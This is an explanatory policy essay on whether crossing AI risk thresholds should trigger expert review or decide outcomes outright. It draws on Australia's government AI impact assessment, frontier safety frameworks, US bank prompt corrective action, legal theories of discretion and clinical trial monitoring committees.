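# Expert discretion in AI oversight when thresholds only trigger review

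## What it means for a threshold to trigger review

Governments and AI companies use thresholds to pick out the AI systems that need closer attention. A threshold is a level set in advance, and crossing it has a stated consequence. It may be an amount of computing power used to train a model, a model's ability to do a dangerous task, or a rating on an official's form. For many thresholds, the only consequence is that somebody has to look at the case more closely. Experts then decide whether the project may go ahead and on what conditions. They usually have discretion, which is the power to choose among several outcomes that the rules allow.

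### The Australian threshold assessment

The Australian government applies a procedure of this kind to its own AI projects. The Digital Transformation Agency, the government's digital adviser, publishes an impact assessment tool for public servants, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to make the assessment compulsory for projects within the scope of the government's AI policy. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), that scope includes any project whose failure could do more than insignificant harm, and any that will materially influence administrative decisions or use personal data.

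One official, the assessing officer, rates eight risks, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence in government. The officer follows the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* to estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, then uses a matrix to turn those estimates into a rating of low, medium or high. The project's overall rating is the highest of the eight.

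The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* allows the assessing officer to recommend skipping the full assessment if satisfied that every risk is low. A second official, the approving officer, must then review the recommendation, confirm that the supporting analysis is satisfactory, and agree. If any risk is medium or higher, the assessing officer has three options: complete the eight further sections of the full assessment, change the project's scope or function until every risk is rated low, or drop the project.

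A medium rating is therefore a trigger, a threshold whose only consequence is that a review must take place. An agency that wants to keep its project unchanged must examine it further, and that examination may end in approval. A bright line settles the outcome by itself, with no later judgement. Australia would have one if its policy barred agencies from deploying any project with a high rating. A rebuttable presumption falls between the two because it settles the outcome unless the affected party shows good reason otherwise. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) briefly describes an example from the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training), but the developer may argue that its model does not.

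Even the highest risk rating in the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* leaves the decision to deploy with the agency responsible for the project. That agency must report a high-risk project to a designated official, with reasons and proposed safeguards, and put it under a board or a senior executive. Once it has decided to deploy, it must also notify the Digital Transformation Agency and review the project at least once a year.

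### Measuring, finding a crossing, judging and permitting

A report that a project "crossed the threshold" may combine four steps: measuring, finding that the measurement lies above the line, judging what ought to follow, and granting permission to go ahead. The Australian case suggests that expert judgement also enters into the measurement, not only into what happens after the crossing.

An officer assessing the risk of discrimination has to judge both its consequence and its likelihood. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* defines a "minor" consequence as limited instances affecting a small number of people, and a "moderate" one as noticeable harm to certain individuals, communities or groups, but it sets no number of people that separates the two. The likelihood ratings are no firmer. The matrix that agencies used in a 2024 pilot, reproduced in the Digital Transformation Agency's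 *Threshold assessment*, rates a minor harm as low risk if it is "unlikely" and medium risk if it is "possible". The choice between those two words decides whether eight more sections follow, and the rules allow the officer making it to come from the business area that wants the project.

Officials who tried the tool found the risk assessment hard. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named it as a particularly challenging section, and participants remarked that officers "don't know what they don't know". The pilot form added to the difficulty by asking for ratings that already took planned safeguards into account. Officers had to judge the risk and the safeguards together, which made "subjective or inconsistent ratings" more likely. The current tool improves on this by asking for inherent risk, meaning the risk before any new safeguards.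 It also keeps the pilot's rule that officers who are unsure or disagree should choose the higher rating. Both rules still depend on an officer noticing the risk.

The pilot gives only a rough indication of how often officers miss a risky project. Agencies reported 43 assessments, of which 22 ended at the threshold stage with low ratings, and only two projects in the whole pilot received a high rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* lists several possible reasons for so few risky cases. One is that officers unfamiliar with AI gave some projects lower ratings than they should have. Others are that the pilot was short and that agencies mostly brought simple, early-stage projects. The pilot examined how officials filled in the form, not whether their answers were right, so its figures can't show which of these reasons account for the result.

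In Australia, deciding whether a project crosses the threshold is the most mechanical of the four steps, because the highest rating decides the result and ratings are not averaged. Officers still have discretion in two places. The approving officer has to be satisfied with the analysis, and the assessing officer can revise the project until it falls below the threshold. Such a revision can be what a regulator wants if the agency removes the risky function, but it can also just describe the project more narrowly. The pilot version also let officers reach a low rating by changing the safeguards, but the current version does not. In half of the survey responses, an approving official had asked for more information before signing, and in 23% none had. This is weak evidence, from a small group of volunteers, that the approving officer's check is more than a formality.

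New South Wales has tried to remove judgement from this part of the process. Its government replaced what it called lengthy, subjective self-assessments with a method that "automatically" sets the level of oversight according to risk, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. This method can ensure that two departments with the same answers get the same level of oversight, but the departments might still answer differently about the same project.

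Deciding what should follow leaves even more room for judgment. An Australian officer who goes on to the full assessment lists the medium and high risks, sets out the safeguards for each, explains how far they help, and chooses an overall rating for the risk that remains, called the residual risk. Whether a given safeguard reduces a high risk to a medium one is a matter of opinion, at best informed opinion.

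Finally, permission is a separate step from review, and the Australian rules for it vary with the risk ratings. When all ratings are low, the approving officer's endorsement closes the assessment and the project can proceed. For riskier projects, the agency must finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment, but under the guidance it should not treat the tool "as authorising proposed AI use". The closing section of the guidance also sets no level of residual risk at which an agency must refuse. An agency can therefore complete the whole review correctly and still have no rule for deciding whether to go ahead.

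### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The Australian tool covers particular uses of AI inside government offices. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, developers and regulators rely on other measurements, of which three kinds matter most. The terms for them vary, and OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, notes that no definitions are universally accepted.

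A compute threshold is a level set in FLOP, like the European figure of 10^25. It is attractive because it is practical to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate compute before the model exists, that there are fairly authoritative ways to count it, and that outsiders who monitor or run computing facilities may be able to verify the total.

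A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, quotes in full. A model reaches that level if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices, people with at most basic training in a relevant technical field, make a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

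A risk threshold is expressed directly as a probability of harm of a given severity. In the standard example, from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Several experts at the summit doubted that anyone could set such figures for frontier AI, because the systems are so new, there is little incident data and one model can serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

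Developers set out their capability thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a document that explains how a company will test its models for severe risks, which safeguards it will add as capabilities grow, and when it will stop. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a document. Nine of them used capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one, according to the National Law Review. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

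Each of the four steps also requires judgement inside a company. Suppose a developer adopts OpenAI's biological threshold. Its staff measure the model's capability by giving it expert-written questions or running trials of how much it helps novices, and they must decide which tasks adequately represent making a weapon. They then decide whether the help they observed was "meaningful". If it was, they must judge whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough before someone authorises the release. Few frameworks define these terms numerically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy at the time defined one threshold, for the acceleration of AI research, in fairly precise quantitative terms, but didn't explain how the company would measure it and gave no numbers for the other thresholds. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds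 to stay flexible while assessment methods are still developing. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, which make it easy to see when a threshold has been crossed, but someone still has to judge which benchmark and score indicate danger.

### Why the threshold does not limit the judgement

Compute and capability thresholds use something easier to measure as a proxy for danger, so they misjudge some cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using a training compute threshold alone, because training compute differs enormously between models for text, images and other kinds of data. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and the total doesn't measure how people will distribute and use the model. Scores for general ability can miss danger too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility that a system trained on certain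 specialised data could be dangerous in one field while performing poorly overall.

Tests of a specific dangerous capability measure risk more closely, but they still mainly show that a harm is possible. They often leave out context, such as who the likely attackers are, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A model can become more dangerous without any change in its test score if a capable group becomes interested in using it.

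If the proxy is sometimes wrong, a legislature can keep a bright line and accept the errors for the sake of certainty, which is sometimes the better choice, or it can use the threshold to trigger a review of the individual case. If it chooses review, the reviewers decide the outcome. They can clear a harmless model that the threshold caught, but they never see a dangerous model below it unless someone has the power to call it in. If Australian officers did rate some risky projects low in the pilot, those projects would likewise have left the process without a full assessment to catch the mistake.

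When a case does reach the experts, the threshold determines when their review starts and little else. A figure such as 10^25 FLOP does not settle what evidence the experts must consider, how sure they must be, what they may conclude, or whether training may continue while they deliberate. It also does not settle how safe is safe enough, which the summit's participants recognised as a question of values. The participants also left open what anyone should do once a threshold is crossed. Any limits on the experts must therefore come from other rules, which would have to meet four requirements.

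The experts' judgement is bounded if rules set in advance which outcomes they may choose, what they must consider, who carries the burden of proof, how long they have and who decides. It is explainable if, when they decide, they record reasons that an informed outsider can follow and dispute. It is reviewable if someone else can examine it, has a standard to test it against and has the power to correct it. It is tied to permission if the result of the review grants, limits, refuses or withdraws permission to train a model, use it internally or release it.

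A system can meet one of these requirements but not another. Australian officials must explain in writing every risk rating they give, but no rating requires their agency to reject a project.

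## Why let a threshold start a review instead of deciding the case

Legal theorists describe the choice between a bright line and a review as a choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance for a whole class of cases, such as a ticket for anyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour. A standard sets a goal, such as safe driving, and leaves an official to decide whether a particular driver met it. A law banning every model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP would be a rule, while a law banning unreasonably dangerous models would be a standard. A threshold that triggers a review combines the two, using a rule to select cases and something closer to a standard to decide them.

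### Rules, standards and their errors

Any rule treats a large group of cases alike, so it gets some of them wrong. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. The rule is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive.

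An official could correct these mistakes one by one, but then the age limit would be only a rule of thumb. Schauer holds that a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it gives the wrong result. Officials who are free to depart from a rule can avoid some of the errors its bluntness causes, but they will also make errors of judgement. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer argues that reducing either kind of error tends to increase the other.

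The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to create, because the people writing it have to work out the answers in advance. A standard costs more to use, both for people trying to work out what it requires and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply how the law applies to them. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but can't predict nearly as confidently how a panel of experts will judge the finished model.

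Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, while a standard takes work to apply in every case, so rules have the greatest advantage when there are many cases. Frontier AI has relatively few. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Individual review is practical at that scale, but it would not be for speeding.

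Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A threshold that combined compute, training data and test scores would be complicated but still a rule. If a crude threshold catches too many safe models, a better threshold may therefore fix the problem without a panel of experts. But lawmakers would need to know in advance which features identify a dangerous model, and for frontier AI they mostly don't.

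Schauer thinks that people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability, and he puts more weight on power. Some rules set up a decision-maker and define which cases it may hear, while others determine how those cases are decided. A trigger is purely a rule of the first sort, and it moves power from those who wrote the threshold to those who conduct the review. That is an improvement if the reviewers, who have seen the model but may be under pressure from its developer, are more likely to be right than legislators who have never seen it.

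### An example with 200 models

Suppose developers want to release 200 models, ten of which are dangerous. A threshold flags nine of the dangerous models and 30 of the 190 safe ones. If the threshold decides each case, it blocks all 39 flagged models, including the 30 safe ones, and lets one dangerous model through.

Now suppose experts review the 39 flagged models and misjudge 10% of both the safe and the dangerous ones. On average, they wrongly block three of the 30 safe models and clear 0.9 of the nine dangerous ones. Adding the one dangerous model that wasn't flagged brings the average number of dangerous releases to 1.9.

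Compared with the bright line, the review allows the release of 27 more safe models and 0.9 more dangerous ones. Leaving aside the resources needed for reviewing, it is the better choice only if a dangerous release does less than 30 times as much harm as a wrongful block (27 / 0.9 = 30). If the worst outcome is a wave of online fraud and a wrongful block keeps a valuable product off the market, the ratio of harms could plausibly be below 30. If a dangerous model could help somebody start a pandemic, the ratio is surely far higher, and the bright line is the better choice.

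The break-even point depends heavily on how good the experts are:

| Method | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Review is better if a dangerous release costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | 30 | 1 | – |
| Review, 1% errors | 0.3 | 1.09 | 330 wrongful blocks |
| Review, 5% errors | 1.5 | 1.45 | 63 wrongful blocks |
| Review, 10% errors | 3 | 1.9 | 30 wrongful blocks |
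| Review, 20% errors | 6 | 2.8 | 13 wrongful blocks |
| Review, 50% errors | 15 | 5.5 | 3.3 wrongful blocks |

The last row describes reviewers who decide by coin toss. Even they do better than the bright line if a dangerous release is only two or three times as bad as a wrongful block, because most of the flagged models are safe. Reviews also take money and time. If that made each review a tenth as bad as a wrongful block, the 39 reviews would lower the break-even point in the 10% case from 30 to about 26.

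Experts need not err equally in both directions. Suppose they clear a model only when the evidence of safety is strong, so that they wrongly clear 2% of the dangerous models and wrongly block 40% of the safe ones. On average, they would block 12 safe models and clear 0.18 dangerous ones. This cautious panel makes many more mistakes in total than a panel with a low, equal error rate in both directions, but it still does better than the bright line as long as a dangerous release is less than 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. For severe risks, which mistakes reviewers are told to avoid can matter more than how many they make.

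One dangerous model gets through in every row of the table. Even perfect reviewers would miss it, because it is below the threshold and they never see it. To catch it, someone would need the power to send models below the threshold to review, which is more contentious than the power to clear a model above it. Schauer gives the similar example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest use of authority, while extending the ban to bears and pigs seems a bigger one, even though both serve the rule's purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models that the numerical thresholds missed.

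### The case for automatic consequences

In the example, a bright line is the better choice when a mistaken release would be catastrophic or the experts are unreliable. For such cases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments and developers define levels of risk that no benefit can justify, covering harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and act before the harm occurs. Where tests measure the danger well enough, a strict capability threshold could stop a model's development or deployment.

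Because data on these risks is scarce, Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For a model whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can bypass almost all of them with clever prompts or further training. With these thresholds, reviewers don't have to judge how much a safeguard reduces the risk, which is one of the judgements they find hardest.

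Experts must still judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. The recommended threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is that a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. It is meant to lead different evaluators with the same resources to the same answer, but the recommendation defines "substantial" only as greater than detectable. An automatic halt would remove the experts' discretion over what happens next and make their discretion over whether the model had crossed the threshold more important.

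Raman and colleagues draw support from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), in which Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 safety measures. One measure was a set of red lines, chosen by a third party, that would immediately halt development or deployment if crossed. Between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that it would effectively reduce risk, depending on which of four risks they were considering, and 97% thought it technically feasible.

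These figures show that many specialists take automatic halts seriously, but they can't show that halts work better than reviews. Only 76 of the 303 experts Uuk and colleagues approached took part, and 7.9% of those worked in industry. The researchers also asked respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator was in charge, which leaves out most of what could go wrong with either approach. Under the same assumptions, respondents rated reviews somewhat higher, with 62–87% endorsing independent pre-deployment audits and 70–86% endorsing pre-deployment risk assessments.

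### What happened when US bank supervisors had to act

In the 1980s, US bank supervisors had wide discretion over how to handle a bank short of capital, the owners' funds that absorb its losses. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 72 cases of banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. The supervisors preferred to work with banks informally, and in about half the cases neither the bank's capital nor its underlying problems improved.

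GAO concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used the strongest measures available. This at most suggests that those measures helped, since supervisors may have reserved them for banks they expected to respond. Still, the weak response is hard to blame on ignorance, because supervisors knew these banks were in trouble.

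In 1991 GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices. Later that year Congress adopted prompt corrective action, a law that requires supervisors to step in when a bank's capital runs low. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) describes the law as a response to weak oversight during the banking crisis of the 1980s. Congress also told regulators to write safety standards on matters other than capital, but the thresholds for prompt corrective action were based only on capital.

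The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the law's first severe test. By mid-2011, more than 300 insured institutions had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund an estimated total of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The Federal Reserve OIG (2011) found that supervisors had applied the law appropriately. It attributed the law's limited effect partly to the sudden economic decline and partly to the reliance on capital. A bank's capital tends to fall after other signs of trouble have appeared, so the required action came late. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reported GAO's view that the law had done little to save troubled banks or limit their cost to the government.

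The same weakness reappeared in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* points out that both banks had strong capital measures the year before. The thresholds therefore gave no early warning. Supervisors still had discretion to act. GAO found that they had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions.

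GAO responded by recommending clearer triggers for action rather than more discretion. In 2011 it had advised regulators to consider thresholds based on something other than capital. GAO later found that they had considered the idea but not adopted it. In 2024 it recommended that Congress consider requiring such thresholds, and that the Federal Reserve adopt measurable criteria for moving from a warning to enforcement.

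None of these evaluations shows how many banks would have failed without prompt corrective action, so they can't settle whether it was better than the discretion it replaced. They do show that required action is of limited use when the measurement that triggers it lags behind the danger. AI regulators have less evidence to rely on than bank supervisors, who at least had long experience measuring capital.

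### The case for triggers

The California report accepts that thresholds are often necessary but points out that risk usually varies by degrees, while a threshold divides models into two groups. It concludes that a training-compute threshold may work best as an "initial filter" that identifies, with little effort, developers who may need closer scrutiny.

A filter can work with a poor proxy because a wrongly flagged model faces only a review, so regulators can set the threshold lower. In the earlier example, suppose a lower threshold flagged all ten dangerous models and 80 safe ones. If the threshold decided the case, it would block all 80 safe models, which few governments would accept. If reviewers who err in 10% of cases decided instead, they would on average block eight safe models and release one dangerous one, compared with three safe models blocked and 1.9 dangerous ones released in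 the original review.

Timing is another reason to start with a review. The California report observes that, unlike compute, a model's test results are available only after it is developed, and its effects on the public only after it is released. The measurements available early enough to prevent harm tend to be the least informative about danger. A regulator can ask questions on the basis of weak early evidence, but an outright ban on the same basis would be much harder to defend.

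Proxies also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of early rules that counted the compute used for pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and on the computing power models use while answering. If a pre-training threshold decided cases automatically, it would keep doing so even though pre-training compute had become a less reliable proxy. Reviewers could consider the newer methods for any model that reached them, but models below the threshold would still escape review. Both the California report and the auditing paper therefore recommend that regulators be able to change thresholds, and the California report stresses that they should be able to replace the metric as well as the figure.

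A trigger also fails if companies can easily avoid it. The California report cites an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and suggests that such an arrangement can lead many to conclude that they aren't. Triggers may have an advantage here, since a company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold if doing so leads only to a review. Anthropic has argued that burdensome consequences discourage developers from declaring that they have crossed a threshold.

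The auditing paper acknowledges that requiring more audits has drawbacks. Some small companies might decide not to launch a product, and higher demand could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor audits. In the example, suppose that reviewing 90 models instead of 39 raised the experts' error rate from 10% to 20%. They would then block 16 safe models and release two dangerous ones, more of each than in the smaller review.

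One way to limit the caseload is to give technically knowledgeable regulators the power to grant rapid exemptions, which the paper calls "triaging." Most of the flagged models in the example are safe, so quick exemptions could save a lot of work. But experts would have to decide on less evidence, and they might exempt a dangerous model.

### Using a lower and a higher threshold

A regulator can combine the two approaches by setting a low threshold that starts a review and a higher one that decides the case. Suppose the low threshold again flags ten dangerous models and 80 safe ones, and the higher one automatically blocks six of the dangerous models and five of the safe ones. Experts review the remaining 79 and err in 10% of cases. On average, this design blocks 12.5 safe models and releases 0.4 dangerous ones, while the original bright line blocks 30 safe models and releases one dangerous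 one.

The result depends on invented numbers, especially the assumption that danger is concentrated among the highest-scoring models. If it is, the higher threshold removes the clearest cases from expert review, including those where a mistake or pressure from the developer would do the most damage. The mixed design is better than reviewing all 90 if a dangerous release is more than 7.5 times as bad as a wrongful block.

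Raman and colleagues propose a partly mixed design. It has a "critical" level of risk below the intolerable one, and they say that not every threshold warrants an immediate halt. They recommend starting with benchmarks, standard sets of questions that are quick and cheap to run. A worrying score would lead to red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model intensively for dangerous abilities. If the results were too uncertain to show which side of the intolerable threshold a model was on, evaluators would collect more data.

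The higher threshold can differ between dangers. Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a bright line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks. Physical defences are often harder, slower and more expensive to build than software patches, so a mistaken release is harder to put right.

Between the two thresholds, the law could also give reviewers a default. Schauer thinks that existing legal systems often treat rules as presumptions, which officials set aside only for particularly strong reasons. A rebuttable presumption against releasing an AI model would leave room for exceptions without requiring reviewers to weigh everything afresh. What the developer could do with the model during the review would also matter.

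The consequences of crossing a threshold can become stronger over time. In Belfield's scheme, developers would at first only have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run. As models became more capable, regulators could demand a risk assessment, and eventually they could refuse to let a run begin until the developer convinced them that the risks were low.

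## What keeps expert discretion within bounds

When a threshold only triggers a review, other rules limit what the reviewers may do. Those rules can leave experts almost nothing to decide or give them nearly complete freedom, and people call both "discretion".

### Three meanings of discretion

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two weak senses of "discretion" from a strong one. In the first weak sense, officials have discretion if they must use judgement to apply a standard. Dworkin's example is a sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men for a patrol. The sergeant has to work out who they are, and he can get the answer wrong. In the second weak sense, officials have discretion if nobody has the authority to change their decision. A baseball umpire has this kind of discretion when he calls a runner out, even if he is mistaken.

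Someone has discretion in the strong sense when no standard binds them on the point they are deciding. Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant to pick any five men. Others may still call the sergeant's choice stupid or spiteful, but they can't say he disobeyed the order.

Dworkin drew the distinction to argue that judges lack strong discretion even in hard cases. Legal philosophers still dispute that argument, but the distinction is useful even if he was wrong. Experts who may approve an AI model only if it is "safe enough" have weak discretion, because they must apply a standard. But if nobody can overrule them, an outsider can hardly tell their position from strong discretion, because even if they made a mistake, no one could establish it.

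### Confining, structuring and checking

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis proposed three ways to control officials' discretion. Confining discretion means setting the limits of an official's power. Structuring it means controlling how the official chooses within those limits, for example through published policies, open findings and fair procedures. Checking it means having someone else, such as a superior or a court, examine the decision.

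Rules keep experts' judgement within bounds by confining it and partly structuring it. They confine it by listing the permitted outcomes and naming who decides, and they structure it by setting required considerations, a burden of proof and a deadline. Davis also counted openly stated reasons as structuring, but those make a judgement explainable rather than bounded, and checking makes it reviewable.

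Frank Remington, a law professor who reviewed the book when it came out, took from it the idea that every government decision has an optimum point between fixed rules and total discretion. He thought people had too often seen only the two extremes, with no discretion for the police and unlimited discretion for prosecutors.

Remington's main example comes from Madison, Wisconsin. In 1969 the police let students hold a dance on one street and later tried to prevent a dance on another, citing a city ordinance against it. The students resisted, and a three-day riot followed. Remington admits that nobody can identify the exact cause, but he suspects that the way the police made the decision had a lot to do with it. Students knew about the earlier dance and knew that streets in richer areas had been closed for soapbox derbies. The police clearly had discretion, but much of the city believed that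 officers should simply enforce the law. Yet when the police chief once asked whether to enforce a park curfew literally, council members told him to use "common sense". A rule that looks absolute can leave officials with discretion that nobody has thought to limit.

### Five kinds of bound

A rule on permitted outcomes lists what the experts may decide. Clinical trials offer strong examples. Many have a monitoring committee, a small group of independent experts who examine the results while the trial is running. Under the *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, the committee could recommend that the organisers continue, change, hold or terminate the trial. The committee in *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, a trial in critically ill patients, had less discretion and could recommend stopping early because the treatment was unsafe,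 but not because the trial looked unlikely to succeed. A rule that let a committee take "appropriate measures" would be weak because it would rule nothing out.

A list of permitted responses can also be too short. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes a trial of hormone therapy in which the number of blood clots crossed the level set for stopping. Instead of stopping the trial, the board advised the organisers to warn every participant, change the protocol to reduce the risk and publish the data on clots. A board that could only continue or stop the trial would have had to make a worse choice.

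Rules can also fix which considerations must or must not count. English courts can strike down a decision that rests on an irrelevant consideration. In 1986, for example, a court ruled against the London borough of Ealing, which had kept certain newspapers out of its public libraries for political reasons to do with their owners. A duty to "have regard to" something is much weaker than this kind of exclusion. In a 1995 planning case, Lord Hoffmann held that an authority that has regard to every material consideration may give each one whatever weight it thinks fit, or none, as long as the result is not irrational. Reviewers whose only duty is to consider public safety could therefore consider it and then do as they had planned. Reviewers can also evade an exclusion by leaving the forbidden reason out of their written account.

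The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and how strong it must be. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* requires "proof beyond reasonable doubt" before its committee advises a change. According to the protocol, this standard can't be specified precisely, but a difference of at least three standard errors may be needed. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result, and chance alone produces a difference of three or more standard errors only about once in 370 tries. The Australian procedure sets a weaker standard, under which the approving officer only has to be "satisfied". The burden matters most when the evidence is poor. If tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, it stays off the market when the developer must prove it safe, but can be released when reviewers must prove it dangerous.

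A strong time limit sets a definite point when experts must act. The trial in critically ill patients required a safety analysis once half the patients had joined. The SafeBoosC III plan also fixed its first analysis, after a third of the patients, but left the timing of any others solely to the committee. Words such as "promptly" set even weaker limits. At Silicon Valley Bank, a deadline for moving from a warning to enforcement would at least have forced supervisors to make a decision. But experts can miss a deadline without consequence unless there is a rule for what happens when time runs out.

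Finally, rules can specify who makes the decision. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* is a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, including who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop. In the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, the monitoring committee gives its view and the steering group decides. The steering committee also had the final say in the trial in critically ill patients, but if it rejected advice to stop, the organisers had to inform the ethics committee. In Madison, responsibility was so unclear that Remington could not find out whether the inspector on the scene, the police chief or the mayor had decided to prevent the dance, or whether anyone had.

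The person or body named to make a decision must also be the one who actually makes it. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a licensing committee had required cinemas to show only films that the British Board of Film Censors had certified. An English court held this unlawful because it gave the final say to a body whose decisions nobody could appeal. An AI regulator that accepted an outside evaluator's verdict without examining it would raise a similar problem.

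### Testing "sufficiently minimize the risk"

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase alone meets very little of what the five bounds require. The tighter rules in the table are invented examples.

| Kind of bound | What the phrase settles | A tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted outcomes | Inadequate safeguards rule out approval | The panel may approve the release, approve it with restrictions from a fixed list, or refuse it |
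| Considerations | Risk counts, but benefits and competitors' models may or may not | The panel must consider the results of four named tests and ignore competitors' release dates |
| Burden of proof | Nothing | The team that wants the release must show that skilled testers failed to defeat the safeguards in 500 hours |
| Time limit | Nothing | The panel has 30 days, and the model stays unreleased until it decides |
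| Named decider | Nothing | The head of safety decides and may not delegate the decision |

The wording is also inconsistent, because minimizing a risk means making it as small as possible, while "sufficiently" implies that some larger amount is acceptable. It doesn't specify how much larger. The phrase is still a standard, so it gives only weak discretion in Dworkin's terms. But two panels could apply it in good faith to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other had misread it.

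### Policies that officials apply too rigidly

Officials can also make the opposite mistake by applying a policy so rigidly that they never consider the case in front of them, even when a legislature gave them discretion because cases differ. Common-law courts call this fettering discretion and treat it as unlawful.

An authority with discretion may adopt a policy for using it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry had refused grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the policy provided the ministry was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A Singapore court later added that a policy must be reasonable and that the authority must disclose it to the people it affects.

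It can be hard to tell whether an official is following a policy or fettering her discretion. For more than 40 years, Singapore's vehicle registrar had relied on customs valuations to calculate a registration fee. When the car importer Komoco objected to the valuations, the registrar replied that "the policy was very clear". The High Court found that she had not considered the objection with an open mind. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2008. It held that she could presume the customs figures were right until somebody showed otherwise, and that Komoco had offered no new evidence. The two courts disagreed about whether anyone could really have rebutted the presumption she had in effect applied.

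The doctrine restricts only officials to whom the law has given a choice, so a legislature can still enact a bright-line rule. If a statute in a common-law country required a regulator to assess every model above 10^26 FLOP individually, the regulator could announce that it would normally refuse permission, but it would have to hear a developer who claimed to be an exception. Courts don't apply the doctrine to a private company's safety panel, but the panel can make the same mistake by approving every model that scores below a certain figure on a benchmark.

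An authority's lack of a policy is harder to challenge than its rigid use of one. A judgment quoted in *Policies and Publicity*, a discussion of recent English, Irish and Canadian cases, held that an authority's failure to adopt a policy in advance does not by itself decide whether its decision was lawful. The law on fettering therefore protects people from policies applied too rigidly, but they can't count on it to limit discretion when there is no policy.

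### How a trial committee uses a stopping boundary

Committees that monitor medical trials have both a numerical threshold and discretion. If a new treatment is clearly better, continuing the trial deprives the comparison group of it. But a committee that checks the results often enough will eventually see a striking difference that is only chance. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect. Testing at the usual 5% significance level after each of ten groups of 30 patients produced a false positive in 19% of the trials.

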